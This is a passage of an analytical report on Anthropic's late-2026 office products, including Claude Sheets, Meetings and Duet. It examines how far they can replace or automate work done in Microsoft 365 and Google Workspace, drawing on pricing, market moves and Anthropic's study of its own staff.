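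The Nasdaq fell another 2.54% on 16 November (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Closes Down 2% as Nasdaq Leads Broad Market Lower*, 2026). On the day after Anthropic's launch, it lost only about 0.84% (EconoTimes, *U.S. Stocks Close Lower as Nasdaq Leads Declines Across Major Indexes*, 2026). The index lost more than 2% twice within eight trading days, so a fall of that size in one technology company was not unusual.

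To isolate the effect of a piece of news, financial researchers estimate how a share would have moved without it. In the simplest version they subtract the market's return from the company's:

*abnormal return = company's return − market's return*

Judging how much the launch could have affected Microsoft's share price requires comparing Forlini's figure for Microsoft with the Nasdaq's movement over the same hours. If, for example, Microsoft had fallen 2% by early afternoon and the Nasdaq had fallen 1.5%, the launch could explain at most about half a percentage point, which is well within the ordinary daily variation of a single share. If the Nasdaq had been flat, the whole 2% would need an explanation.

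A comparison with the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would help only a little. A threat to office suites should hurt both companies, but Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so Workspace matters less to its share price than Office does to Microsoft's. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, and Claude Meetings depends on Google Meet. So Alphabet's shares could have held steady even if investors expected Claude to take customers from office suites.

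The share prices of smaller companies that mainly sell workplace software, such as Asana and monday.com, would be a more sensitive test. If their shares fell sharply while chipmakers' shares held up, investors were probably worried about competition from Claude. Larger losses among chipmakers would suggest that investors were selling AI stocks in general, as they did on 5 November.

Anthropic's share offering is a further complication, because the company published its price range on the same day. Lior Prosor, a venture investor whom Forlini interviewed, thought the discount was steeper than the market had expected. Microsoft owns a stake in Anthropic, so a low price was mildly bad news for Microsoft too. Some funds may also have sold large technology stocks to raise cash for the offering, which Reuters put at up to $64.4 billion.

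Even if the launch caused the entire fall, customers had been able to use the spreadsheet for only a few hours, and no company had had time to cancel an Office subscription. Investors would have been pricing in what Anthropic might build over several years and how Microsoft might respond.

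## How far the tools can replace an office suite

A company that cancelled Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace would lose its word processor and spreadsheet. Its employees' email addresses, calendars and shared files also depend on the suite, and their logins for other programs often do too. Anthropic now has its own version of some of these, and for the rest, Claude works with whatever the customer already has.

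### The functions compared

The table describes the three products in early December 2026. Copilot and Gemini work inside most of the Microsoft and Google programs listed.

| Function | Microsoft 365 | Google Workspace | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Word | Docs | Claude Docs; also edits Word files and Google Docs |
| Spreadsheets | Excel | Google Sheets | Claude Sheets, with simple functions; also edits Excel files and Google Sheets |
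| Slides | PowerPoint | Google Slides | Claude Slides; also edits PowerPoint files and Google Slides |
| Mail | Outlook, with a mailbox for each employee | Gmail, with a mailbox for each employee | No mailboxes; works with Outlook and Gmail |
| Calendar | Outlook | Google Calendar | No calendar; works with Outlook and Google Calendar |
| File storage | OneDrive and SharePoint | Drive | Keeps files made in Claude; works with files in the suites' storage |
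| Video calls | Teams | Meet | No call service; joins Google Meet calls |
| Identity and administration | Entra, for logins to Microsoft's and other companies' programs | Admin console, with logins for Google's and other companies' programs | Controls for Claude itself |
| Records and compliance | Purview | Vault | Activity logs and a compliance interface for the use of Claude |

Most people think of an office suite as documents, spreadsheets and slides, and Anthropic has a product for each. The other parts of a suite listed in the table are less visible to employees and harder to replace.

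Claude can sort an inbox and write replies in Outlook. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Microsoft 365*, the drafts and calendar invitations stay there until the user clicks send. Claude Tag can read Gmail and Google Calendar if an administrator connects them. In both cases Microsoft's or Google's servers receive the messages, so a company would still need a mail service to use Claude for email.

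Claude can search, copy, create, share and delete files through the Google Drive connector, according to Anthropic's *Google Drive*. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude cannot read a file's comments or suggested edits through the connector. If someone in finance has written in a comment that a salary figure is provisional, Claude sees the figure but not the comment.

Identity management matters most when people join or leave. On an employee's last day, an administrator can disable one Microsoft Entra account and shut off that person's mail, files and any outside programs that use the same login. Claude's administrator can remove the person from Claude, but the company still needs another system to manage access to everything else.

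Companies also have to keep records. A company that expects a lawsuit may have to preserve emails and documents even if employees try to delete them. Microsoft Purview and Google Vault can do that. Anthropic offers large customers audit exports, encryption keys that the customer manages, and a Compliance API through which the customer's own software can retrieve records of how employees use Claude. These features can help persuade a cautious legal department to allow Claude, but they do not preserve the company's email.

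### Claude inside the two suites

Anthropic puts considerable effort into serving customers who plan to keep their office suite. In May 2026 it made Claude generally available in Excel, PowerPoint and Word and opened a beta for Outlook, as it announced in *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook*. The Outlook version has since left beta. A user can open a brief in Word, have Claude build a financial model from it in Excel and then turn the result into slides, in one conversation. The version for Excel, PowerPoint and Word is available through Microsoft's own add-in store, Microsoft Marketplace.

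Anthropic added support for Google's programs on 6 October. *Claude now works with Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a sidebar, still in beta, in which Claude reads and edits the open file. By default, the user approves each edit first. Users can also start in Claude and have the Google file open beside the conversation. Claude could already reach files in Drive, but Franzen (2026), in *You can now open Claude directly in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides*, explains that it could not show and edit them live. He concludes that Workspace customers no longer have to choose Gemini just because it is closest to their files.

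Claude can do more in a Google spreadsheet than Anthropic describes for Claude Sheets. It can build charts and pivot tables, which summarize long lists, such as spending by department. It can also move data into Python, a programming language, to clean it or combine several lists, and write the results back. Anthropic directs Claude Sheets users to Excel if they need more than simple functions, so a finance team that likes Claude has a practical reason to keep its old spreadsheet program.

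The pricing also gives customers a reason to keep their office suite. Every paid Claude plan includes access to Claude inside the Microsoft and Google programs, so a customer that gave up Excel would lose part of what it pays Anthropic for. A Workspace customer that left Google entirely would also lose Claude Meetings.

One small default favours files outside Google's suite. If a user asks for "a Google Slides deck", Claude makes one in Google's format, but Anthropic notes that a request for just a "deck" or a "doc" produces a local file. People in a hurry tend to leave out the brand name, so over a year many new files could end up outside Google Drive without anyone having decided to move.

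### Paying users and prices

Microsoft said in January 2026 that organisations paid for more than 450 million Microsoft 365 seats. After the company's October results, Redmond (2026) put the number at 470 million in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*.

Far fewer people have the full version of Copilot, which costs extra. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026) reported 15 million paid Copilot seats in January, worth $5.4 billion a year at list price. That implies:

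*$5.4 billion ÷ 15 million seats ÷ 12 months = $30 per seat per month*

Large customers may negotiate a lower price. Microsoft had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats by the end of July (Microsoft, 2026), or about 6% of its later total for Microsoft 365. In October, it gave no new seat total, as Millward (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, and instead reported that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter.

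Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, noted that the seat count excludes consumer subscriptions and Copilot Chat, a more basic assistant that many Microsoft 365 subscribers already have. Claude therefore competes with a free alternative in many offices that haven't bought Copilot.

Microsoft raised the price of its suite in mid-2026. Microsoft 365 E3, a common plan at large companies, went from $36 to $39 per user per month under a price list announced in December 2025. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros expected the increases to bring in about $10 billion more. If that figure is annual, it comes to less than $2 a month for each of 450 million seats, which is probably too little to make a company take the trouble to leave.

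Google instead includes Gemini in the subscription for Workspace business plans. In January 2025 it stopped selling Gemini as an extra and raised the Business Standard plan from $12 to $14 per user per month on an annual contract. Google has usually counted paying organisations, which can be anything from a five-person shop to a bank, so its totals aren't comparable with Microsoft's seat counts.

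An employer with Microsoft 365 can drop Copilot, keep Word and Excel, and put the $30 towards Claude, while a Workspace customer saves nothing by ignoring Gemini. Claude is therefore more likely to replace Copilot than to replace either office suite. Microsoft can counter this with E7, which combines Copilot with an expensive version of the suite, security software and tools for managing agents. Customers who buy E7 cannot drop Copilot alone, and Microsoft says it already has millions of paid seats.

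### Microsoft's ties with Anthropic

Microsoft uses Anthropic's models for some of Copilot's editing in Office files, according to Franzen. That softens the rivalry, since Anthropic could lose some of this business if fewer people used Copilot.

Microsoft can also take its business away from Anthropic. In July its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that in the company's new system "every model is substitutable". He said that for the most common tasks in Excel, a small Microsoft model matched the quality of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at a much lower cost. The comparison was Microsoft's own and did not involve Claude, but Microsoft could replace Claude in the same way. By October, 90% of Copilot requests went through an automatic mode that chooses a model for each task. The risk of being replaced gives Anthropic good reason to want customers of its own, so supplying Microsoft makes the rivalry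 between them stronger.

Microsoft also owns a stake in Anthropic, which produced a gain of $3.2 billion in the three months to June 2026. In the same quarter, the division that included Office and LinkedIn had revenue of $37.8 billion. The gain reflects a change in the stake's value, while the revenue comes in every quarter, so it would make little financial sense for Microsoft to let its suite decline for the sake of its Anthropic shares. Still, the shares would give Microsoft some compensation if Claude succeeds.

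The cloud business ties the companies together more closely. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft also sells Claude through Foundry, its service for companies that build software with AI, and customers can run Claude for Microsoft 365 through it. Microsoft can then earn cloud revenue from an employee who chose Claude over Copilot, as well as the subscription for the employee's copy of Excel.

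Microsoft has another reason to keep working with Anthropic. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* (Law, 2026) quotes Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who said the partnership helps Microsoft depend less on OpenAI. She estimated that about 45% of Microsoft's contracted but undelivered commercial business was still tied to OpenAI. Cutting off Anthropic to protect Copilot would increase that dependence.

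### Google's ties with Anthropic

Like Microsoft, Google is both a shareholder in Anthropic and a supplier to it. In October 2025, Google and Anthropic announced a deal worth tens of billions of dollars for Anthropic to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Anthropic needs more computing as people give Claude more work, and Google supplies some of it.

Unlike Microsoft, Google has an assistant built on its own leading models, so a Workspace customer who opens Claude in the sidebar of a Google document is using it instead of Gemini. Google loses little at first, because the customer has already paid for Gemini as part of the subscription and the file stays in Drive. It would be a more serious problem for Google if a company moved its shared documents into Claude Docs and Sheets, since that company might eventually need fewer Workspace seats.

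If employees get used to asking Claude, Google will find it harder to use Gemini to justify raising the price of Workspace, as it did in 2025, even if customers keep their files there.

### What Microsoft and Google have done

Microsoft and Anthropic had both moved towards the same kind of product before 10 November. On 28 October Nadella presented a new Copilot that combines chat, longer office tasks, agents that run on their own and programming. In the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) he says it has "all of Office built in" and calls it "the new OS for work", meaning the operating system through which people reach everything else. Two weeks later Anthropic put a spreadsheet inside its assistant, which was a harder job than Microsoft's because Microsoft already owned Excel.

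Nadella's other argument was about the information customers already keep in Microsoft 365, which Microsoft now makes available to agents through a service called Work IQ. He had made the underlying case in July, when he called AI models "an input" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). On this view, a customer can change models whenever a better or cheaper one appears, while its information stays in Microsoft 365. Anthropic, by contrast, is betting that people will choose the assistant first and care less about which company's program holds the file.

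Large employers are still adding Copilot to what they buy from Microsoft. Nadella said that Volkswagen planned to give it to more than 330,000 employees, and that the number of customers with over 50,000 Copilot seats had grown eightfold in a year. We can't tell from an announced deployment how much each employee will use Copilot, and some of the same companies may also pay for Claude.

From 1 December, Microsoft is also turning on usage charges by default for small and medium-sized businesses on one Copilot plan. The limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, which businesses can lower to zero. The charges let Microsoft earn more from heavy users, as Anthropic does from programmers. They may also lead some small firms to look more closely at what they spend on AI and compare it with the cost of Claude.

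By early October, Franzen reported, Gemini in Google Sheets could build new spreadsheets and carry out whole tasks in existing ones, as well as answering questions and writing formulas. A Workspace customer who asks for a hiring budget can get one from Gemini in a mature spreadsheet program, at no extra cost. Claude Sheets has to offer that customer a better result, or a useful link to other work in Claude.

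### Whether Anthropic needs to match every function

Counting the functions that Anthropic's tools lack could understate their challenge to Microsoft and Google. Most people use a small part of Excel, and many of its menus are there so that users can do calculations themselves. An employee who can ask for spending by department and get a correct table has little need for a pivot-table menu. Claude can calculate the answer with code and use the spreadsheet mainly to display it. The file format would also matter less, because Claude could use the same figures to produce an Excel file for the auditor, slides for the board and a web page for the team.

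Claude for Microsoft 365 already works a little like this. When a user changes an assumption, Claude can update both the model in Excel and the chart in PowerPoint. Someone who works that way all day may start to see Office as a set of output formats, and an employer might then ask whether everyone needs an expensive plan.

The case for replacing an office suite is strongest for new, fairly simple files. A hiring budget that five people use for a month does not need Excel's full range of functions. The case is weaker for a bank's valuation model, because reviewers need to trace each number through its formulas. Many companies also have years of old spreadsheets, some containing small programs that only Excel can run. An agent may eventually convert these, but someone has to check the conversion, and the saving on a few Excel licences might not cover the cost of that work.

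The argument also doesn't apply to the lower half of the table, because better reasoning does not give Claude a mail server or a company-wide login. Anthropic could build those, or a customer could buy them separately from cheaper suppliers and use Claude for documents. A new firm with ten employees could do that fairly easily, but a hospital or a bank would have to replace systems that its other software depends on.

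How far the tools can replace an office suite also depends on how often Claude Sheets makes errors. Anthropic's description gives examples of what it can make but no error rates. The page for Claude for Microsoft 365 has favourable customer statements, including one that ServiceNow, a business software company, is adopting it rapidly. These statements are weak evidence about Claude Sheets because Anthropic chose them and they concern Claude working in Microsoft's programs.

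A useful test would be to give the same budget task to Claude Sheets, Excel with Claude and Excel with Copilot, then count the wrong formulas and time how long a person takes to correct them. Testers would have to record which model Copilot used, since it may be one of Anthropic's. If Claude did equally well in its own spreadsheet and in Excel, that would strengthen the case for doing without Excel's extra functions. Much better results in Excel would suggest that those functions still matter even when an agent does the work.

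### The evidence that would settle it

Licence renewals are better evidence than Claude sign-ups of whether Claude is replacing an office suite, because a company can sign up for Claude and keep every Microsoft licence. If an employer has as many office workers as before but renews fewer suite seats, and those workers now keep their files in Claude, Claude has replaced part of the suite.

The number of employees matters because companies also cut seats when they cut jobs. If Claude helped a firm manage with 50 fewer analysts, Microsoft would lose 50 seats even though everyone who remained still used Excel. That loss would come mainly from automation, not from a rival spreadsheet.

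Microsoft's published totals are only a rough guide. Paid Microsoft 365 seats grew 5% in the year to September 2026, compared with 6% in the previous quarter's report. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, blamed part of the weakness on poor selling of E3 and standalone products. The quarter ended before Claude Sheets launched in November, so the launch cannot have caused the slowdown. Most of the growth came from small businesses and frontline workers, such as shop and warehouse staff, and gains there could hide losses among the analysts and managers Anthropic is trying to win.

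Revenue is even less reliable for this purpose. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* gives 17% growth for its commercial Microsoft 365 cloud business, more than three times the growth in seats. Higher prices, more expensive plans and Copilot can all raise revenue even if the number of seats doesn't change. The figure also includes GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, whose sales don't show whether people still use Word.

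Microsoft's next results, due in late January 2027, will cover only about seven weeks in which customers could use Claude Sheets. Many large customers sign for a year or longer and could not have left by then. The first signs may be smaller, such as a customer dropping Copilot, moving some staff from the E5 plan to the cheaper E3, or renewing for one year instead of three. None of these changes would prove that Claude was the reason, so researchers would also have to ask the companies what their employees now use and where they keep the current version of a shared file.

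## The launch as automation of office work beyond coding

People who see the launch as automation expect office workers to start handing whole tasks to an AI system and checking the results, as many programmers already do. They care less about which spreadsheet program a company uses than about whether a person or Claude fills in the spreadsheet. If Claude does part of an analyst's job, the employer's costs can change even if everyone keeps using Excel.

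### The comparison with programming

Forlini made the comparison most directly, writing in Fortune that Claude Code had reinvented software engineering and that Anthropic now wanted to "do the same across the corporate workplace".

Ami Vora, the chief product officer, said at the San Francisco event that engineers can delegate entire tasks but most other teams cannot yet. She said the new products would bring knowledge workers the benefits that programmers had enjoyed "for over a year".

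Anthropic had made a similar promise in February 2026, when Kate Jensen, its head of Americas, said on a livestream that Claude had transformed developers' work in 2025 and "will do the same for knowledge work" in 2026. According to VentureBeat, she also called the previous year's hype about AI agents in companies "mostly premature", since many trial projects had never reached everyday use, which she blamed on the approach rather than a lack of effort.

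According to Vora, Jensen's forecast had not come true with seven weeks left in 2026, and most teams outside engineering still worked much as before, though Claude Cowork had been out for ten months. Anthropic responded by targeting teams. Forlini says it wants to make Claude an active member of a team, whereas earlier tools mostly made individuals faster. Teams may also have changed little because office work is harder to hand over than programming.

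Nicholas Lin, the product lead, made a more modest promise of "no more switching tabs", which means that people do the same work with fewer interruptions. InternetUA's *Anthropic виходить на ринок офісних програм, кидаючи виклик Microsoft і Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, reports that he called Claude Sheets fairly basic and unsuitable for complex work such as financial modelling. He recommended Anthropic's add-ins for existing spreadsheet programs for such work, and said that Microsoft's and Google's products had their place.

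Financial modelling is some of the most skilled spreadsheet work in an office. If Claude takes over much of it, Lin's advice suggests it will do so inside Excel first. Anthropic could then automate much of an analyst's work without taking customers from Microsoft 365.

### The label "Frontier Work"

The label "Frontier Work" for Anthropic's push into office work has no clear source. The closest wording from Anthropic itself is the title of the launch event, "The Briefing: Work at the Frontier Livestream". The Briefing is a series of events, mainly for business customers. Jensen spoke at the February edition, "Enterprise Agents" (programme in Anthropic's *The Briefing*, 2026). The September edition was called "AI for Global Benefit".

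"Work at the Frontier" was the name of one event, and Anthropic does not seem to have used it for a campaign or a group of products. "Frontier Work" is probably a second-hand rewording, and no news outlet appears to have repeated it in covering the launch. Fortune wrote about "office productivity tools" and TechCrunch about "workplace features", while Anthropic uses the individual product names in its own posts.

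The word "frontier" is also too common in the industry to identify one company's products, because AI companies use it for their most capable models. Early in 2026 OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform where companies build and manage agents, according to the American broadcaster KTVZ. Anthropic used the word when it invited people to join it at a Microsoft conference on 17 November and "experience Claude at the frontier".

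### From answering a question to joining a team

The change Anthropic proposes has three stages. A monthly sales review meeting shows how they differ.

1. **A person asks for help.** An analyst pastes the sales figures into a chat and asks Claude to summarise them. She copies the summary into her report, checks it and writes the rest herself. Claude knows only what she has pasted.
2. **A person hands over a task.** The analyst asks for the whole report. Claude plans the steps, fetches the figures from the company's systems, builds the charts and returns a draft. She decides what she wants and checks the result, but no longer does the steps in between.
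3. **An agent works with the team.** Claude is in the review meeting. Someone wonders aloud why sales fell in the north and asks Claude to look into it, and the team can discuss the answer before the call ends. The analyst may not have been involved at all.

In the third stage, nobody has to write up the background to the task, because Claude has followed the discussion. But it is also less clear who should check the work. In the second stage, the analyst who asked for the report will probably read it carefully. After a meeting of eight people, each may assume that someone else has checked Claude's figures.

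Claude normally starts work when someone asks it to, although many descriptions of this stage suggest that it starts unasked. In Anthropic's example of the customer event, people ask Claude for something four times. In Claude Meetings, however, Claude writes notes and action items without being asked once it is in a call. With auto-join on, it can also enter a call that nobody added it to that day.

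Some headlines slightly overstated what the product does. Anthropic says that Claude can "start on work" during a call, and the TechCrunch passage on Slashdot similarly describes Claude beginning tasks while people are still talking. *Anthropic launches AI that starts working before your meeting ends* (Lacsina, 2026), published by Gulf News, has a second headline in which Claude can "complete tasks as you talk". Claude can finish a small task, such as finding last year's cost, but a plan that colleagues still have to correct is only a draft.

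### The products that led there

Anthropic reached the third stage through a series of releases over nearly two years.

**Claude Code (February 2025)** let programmers delegate tasks. Advisor Perspectives (2026) counted it among the best-regarded coding tools at companies such as Netflix, Spotify and Nvidia. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, six months after it became generally available, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic's New AI Model Targets Coding, Enterprise Work* (2026). That figure projects recent sales over a full year, so customers had not yet paid that much, but it was strong evidence that people would pay to delegate whole tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic added teams of agents, in which several work on a programming job at once.

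**Claude Cowork (12 January 2026)** let people who don't program delegate tasks. It could turn a pile of screenshots into a list of expenses, rename the files in a messy folder, or draft a report from scattered notes. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic presented it as a move from conversation to handing work to an agent. Axios also raised the problem of "workslop", AI-made work with so many mistakes that correcting it takes more time than the AI saved. Anthropic replied that this worry had shaped how it built Cowork.

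In February Anthropic added plug-ins for particular professions, including human resources, investment banking and design. It developed them with partners such as FactSet, which sells financial data.

**Claude Tag (June 2026)** put Claude into a team's Slack, where several colleagues could see and direct it in the same conversation. Cowork had worked for only one person at a time. *Claude Code's Next Era* (Latent.Space, 2026) lists Claude Tag among that summer's main releases and links to earlier coverage that called it "multiplayer" and "proactive".

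**The merger of Cowork and chat (16 September 2026)** let users delegate tasks in the ordinary Claude app, at first only on Pro and Max subscriptions. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic brings Cowork directly inside Claude's chat interface* that many customers had not known which tab to choose for a task. Someone who would never have opened a separate agent can now end up using one after typing an ordinary request. Wheatley adds that a single app makes it easier for Anthropic to bundle features into a subscription and for employers to control how their staff use AI. Claude Code remained a separate product.

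**Claude Dashboards (October 2026)**, the first version of Claude Data, let teams put quick questions to their company's data.

**Claude Duet (21 October 2026)** comes closest to an agent that starts work by itself. *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026) compares it to a digital secretary. Each morning it sends a short brief on the most important items in the user's connected apps, and during the day it watches for messages that need attention. It can also schedule meetings, prepare sales forecasts and build simple web apps. The user writes or talks to it like a colleague, in one continuous conversation, and it returns finished work for review.

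Because Duet keeps working in the background, Anthropic made it ask the user before taking important actions and added an automatic filter that checks its messages for leaks of sensitive information. Anthropic released Duet as a research preview and warned that it might misread a conversation or misjudge what is urgent. Misjudging urgency can do real damage, since the user may never look at a message that Duet left out of the morning brief.

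Duet, an agent that can watch an inbox, launched only for Pro and Max subscribers, while Meetings, which brings Claude into meetings, is only for Team and Enterprise plans. Unless Anthropic has since widened access to Duet, no customer can get both on one plan.

### Help, automation and replacement

The coverage of these products often runs three claims together. Meeting notes make the differences easy to see.

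| Claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Help | A person still does the task, with less effort | A colleague takes notes and Claude tidies them up |
| Automation | Claude does the task, and a person at most assigns and checks it | Claude takes the notes and a colleague corrects them |
| Replacement | The employer needs fewer people | The company does not refill the post of the assistant who used to take notes |

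Automation saves time only if checking takes less time than the task did:

*time saved = time the task used to take − time spent assigning and checking it*

Suppose a project coordinator works 40 hours a week and spends five of them on notes and schedules. If Claude takes these over and the coordinator needs an hour to check them, the coordinator saves four hours, or 10% of the week. If the notes are full of mistakes and checking takes five hours, Claude has automated the task without saving any time, which is the simplest form of the workslop problem.

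Even a real time saving does not have to lead to job cuts. Ten coordinators who each save four hours a week save 40 hours in total, one person's working week. Their employer could cut a post, take on more projects, or give the coordinators more time for their existing ones. Each of the ten still has 36 hours of other work, so cutting a post would mean dividing one person's remaining duties among the other nine. The employer's decision depends on demand for its work and on whether those duties are easy to pass on.

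One product can also help one employee and automate part of another's job. When a sales manager asks Claude Data why orders fell, the tool helps the manager but takes over a task from the analyst who used to write that query. Anthropic can therefore advertise the tool as help and a reporter can call it automation without either being wrong.

### What Anthropic claimed and what the press added

Anthropic described much of the November launch as help for people doing their work. In its post about the tools, it said that many people use Claude as a "thought partner", and it called Sheets a spreadsheet that Claude "builds and edits with you". Lin's remark about tabs is another example.

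But Anthropic claimed automation too. It said that in Meetings, Claude writes the notes and action items "so no one on the call has to". In September, it had summarized *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* with "Hand over the task and Claude does the work. You keep the final say." The user still has authority over the result but no longer does the task. Vora also praised engineers who delegate entire tasks. Reporters who wrote about automation in November were therefore following the company's own account, even where Anthropic avoided the word.

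Anthropic does not appear to have claimed at the launch that the tools would let employers manage with fewer people. That is weak evidence of what it expects, because employees have to accept the tools, and few would welcome a product advertised as their replacement.

Anthropic's product announcements left out the question of jobs, but the company has been more open about it in its research. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior technical positions had become a smaller share of the company's hiring while its use of agents grew quickly. They suggested that Anthropic could be an early sign of how AI will change the demand for labour in the wider economy. A fast-growing company can hire more juniors even as their share of hiring falls, so this finding does not show layoffs or a drop in junior hiring.

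The press turned a claim about tasks into one about jobs. Fortune's headline described a "push to reinvent white collar jobs", which could mean changing them without removing any. Forlini then considered what would follow if the products could "automate a meaningful portion of non-coding roles", though she did not claim that they could. Her phrase could mean, for example, that Claude would do a fifth of the work in every role, changing everyone's job, or all the work in a fifth of the roles, leaving those people without jobs. She did not say which she meant, but her point about subscriptions holds either way.

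Predictions of lost jobs were plainer earlier in the year. In January, ten months before Anthropic released the meeting assistant, Advisor Perspectives wrote about Claude's new abilities in general. It said the consequences of an AI system that acts on a computer were impossible to predict but "may well be painful for some white-collar workers".

In February, much of the alarm was about companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026) described a "market meltdown" after Anthropic released tools that made people ask whether AI could make entire businesses obsolete. KTVZ reported that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, lost nearly 16% of its value in one day, and that shares of LegalZoom, an online legal service, sank almost 20%. Bousquette's *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work* (2026) also described market worries about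 business software makers.

Investors who sold those shares were betting against suppliers, not necessarily predicting that office workers would lose their jobs. A law firm might cancel its Thomson Reuters research service because Claude can do the searches, but keep all its lawyers to judge the results. Or it might keep the service, connect Claude to it and hire fewer junior lawyers.

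## Whether the gains in coding carry over to other office work

Anthropic estimated in its labour-market research that language models could in theory perform 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. But by Ami Vora's account, most other teams do not delegate whole tasks as programmers already do. Part of the reason may be how long it takes to check whether Claude has done a job properly.

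### Why code suits agents

A programmer can often check an agent's work without reading all of it, by running tests. A test is a short program that runs the code on a problem with a known answer. Suppose an online shop takes 10% off orders over $100. One test submits an order for $120 and expects a price of $108. If the agent's new code returns $120, the test fails within seconds, and the agent can look for the mistake and try again before a person gets involved. A large program can have thousands of such tests, and programmers wrote many of them for their own use long before they had agents.

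Code also suits language models because it is text, which they are trained on, and because the codebase already contains most of the background an agent needs.

Mistakes in code are also usually easy to undo. Programmers use version control, which records each change and can restore any earlier version. An agent can work on a copy of the code, and if the result is useless, the programmer can delete the copy without affecting the shop's customers.

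Even so, code isn't safe to accept unread. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of. If the shop meant the discount to start at exactly $100, the agent's code and the test may contain the same mistake, and the test would still pass. If faulty code charges ten thousand customers the wrong price, restoring the old version doesn't refund them.

### Budgets, plans and meeting notes

Office documents share these advantages to different degrees.

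| Work | Quick check | Material in one place | Easy to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Often, with automated tests | Mostly, in the program's files | Yes, until release |
| Hiring budget | For the sums, not the assumptions | Partly; the rest is in contracts, emails and people's heads | Until someone approves it |
| Project plan | For dates and missing owners, not for whether it will work | Rarely | Until people act on it |
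| Meeting notes | Only against the transcript or people's memories | Mostly, in the call itself | Until people rely on them |

A budget comes closest to code, because spreadsheet formulas are a kind of program. Claude can confirm that twelve monthly figures add up to the annual one. But a budget also contains guesses. If a company plans to fill six jobs in March, at $8,000 a month each, and fills them in June, the budget overstates salaries by $144,000 even though every formula is correct. Only someone who knows how slowly the company hires would have spotted the problem.

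A project plan is harder to check than code. Software can find a task with no owner, or one that starts before the work it depends on has finished. But people find out only months later whether a supplier delivered on time, and by then it is too late to send the plan back to Claude.

Errors in meeting notes are hard to spot because a wrong entry looks like a right one. If Claude assigns Maria a task that Martin accepted, the sentence is still plausible. People who were on the call can correct it if they read the notes, but by then Maria may have spent a morning on Martin's task.

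The user's own knowledge therefore matters a great deal. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can assemble a broad overview of research in minutes, but that its value depends on the user's expertise in judging it. He added that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks. Those tasks often also take the longest to check.

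### Certified queries and tracked edits

Two features of the November tools could make checking quicker. Certified queries in Claude Data, which use an approved way of calculating a figure, are the closer of the two to a programmer's tests, because a specialist checks the calculation once and many people can use it. An hour of the specialist's time could cover a hundred charts. But like tests, certified queries help only with questions somebody has foreseen, and a manager's unusual question may have no approved definition.

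In Claude Sheets, the outline of each edit resembles the list of changed lines that programmers read before they accept new code. But a changed cell may feed formulas on several other tabs, and the outline cannot show which cells Claude should have changed but didn't.

A team can add its own tests to a spreadsheet. Accountants have long built in check cells, such as one that turns red when the departments' totals do not match the company's. Claude could write these too, but if it has misread the budget, its checks may repeat the mistake. A person who knows the budget should therefore decide what the checks need to catch.

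### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic has extended its use of agents well beyond its programming teams, and it published figures on the results in October 2026. Wilmers and colleagues at the company combined employment records with logs of AI use, calendars, Slack messages, a staff survey and hiring managers' notes, and interviewed 17 employees.

By August, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. According to PyTorchKR, a Korean programmers' forum, the ratio counts only sessions that an employee started and directed. It adds together the hours of agents running side by side, so an engineer running ten agents for an hour produces ten agent hours. For employee hours, the researchers multiplied the headcount by 40 hours a week. The ratio therefore measures how heavily Anthropic uses agents and does not mean that they did six times as much as the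 staff.

Output per person is more informative. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, gives the increases since December 2025:

| Output per person | Multiple of the December 2025 level |
|---|---|
| Code changes per engineer | 5.1 |
| Data queries per data scientist | 3.1 |
| Contracts per legal employee | 3.1 |
| Deals per salesperson | 1.7 |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 |

The gains reached office work, but unevenly. Legal staff handled three times as many contracts, while recruiters increased their hires by less than 50%. One possible reason is that a deal or a hire needs another person's agreement, and an agent can do little to speed up a customer's or candidate's decision. One account executive estimated that Claude had taken over about 20% of their earlier tasks, and another now talks to 30% more customers. The first case is automation as defined in the last section, and the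 second shows one use for the time automation frees.

Anthropic was also growing very fast, and its salespeople had popular models to sell, so some of the increase would have happened without agents. To isolate the effect of agents, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Output rose after adoption, and Dominguez reports the same pattern in sales.

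The researchers then tested whether the agents' code was worse by comparing code each person's agents wrote with code that person wrote by hand in the same month and part of the program. Colleagues deleted or reversed both kinds at the same rate. This is reassuring about code, and the comparison was possible because version control records those changes. For contracts, the study measures output by the number processed, and a badly drafted clause may go unnoticed for years.

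### Reading, managing and meeting

People have become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for someone to answer. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

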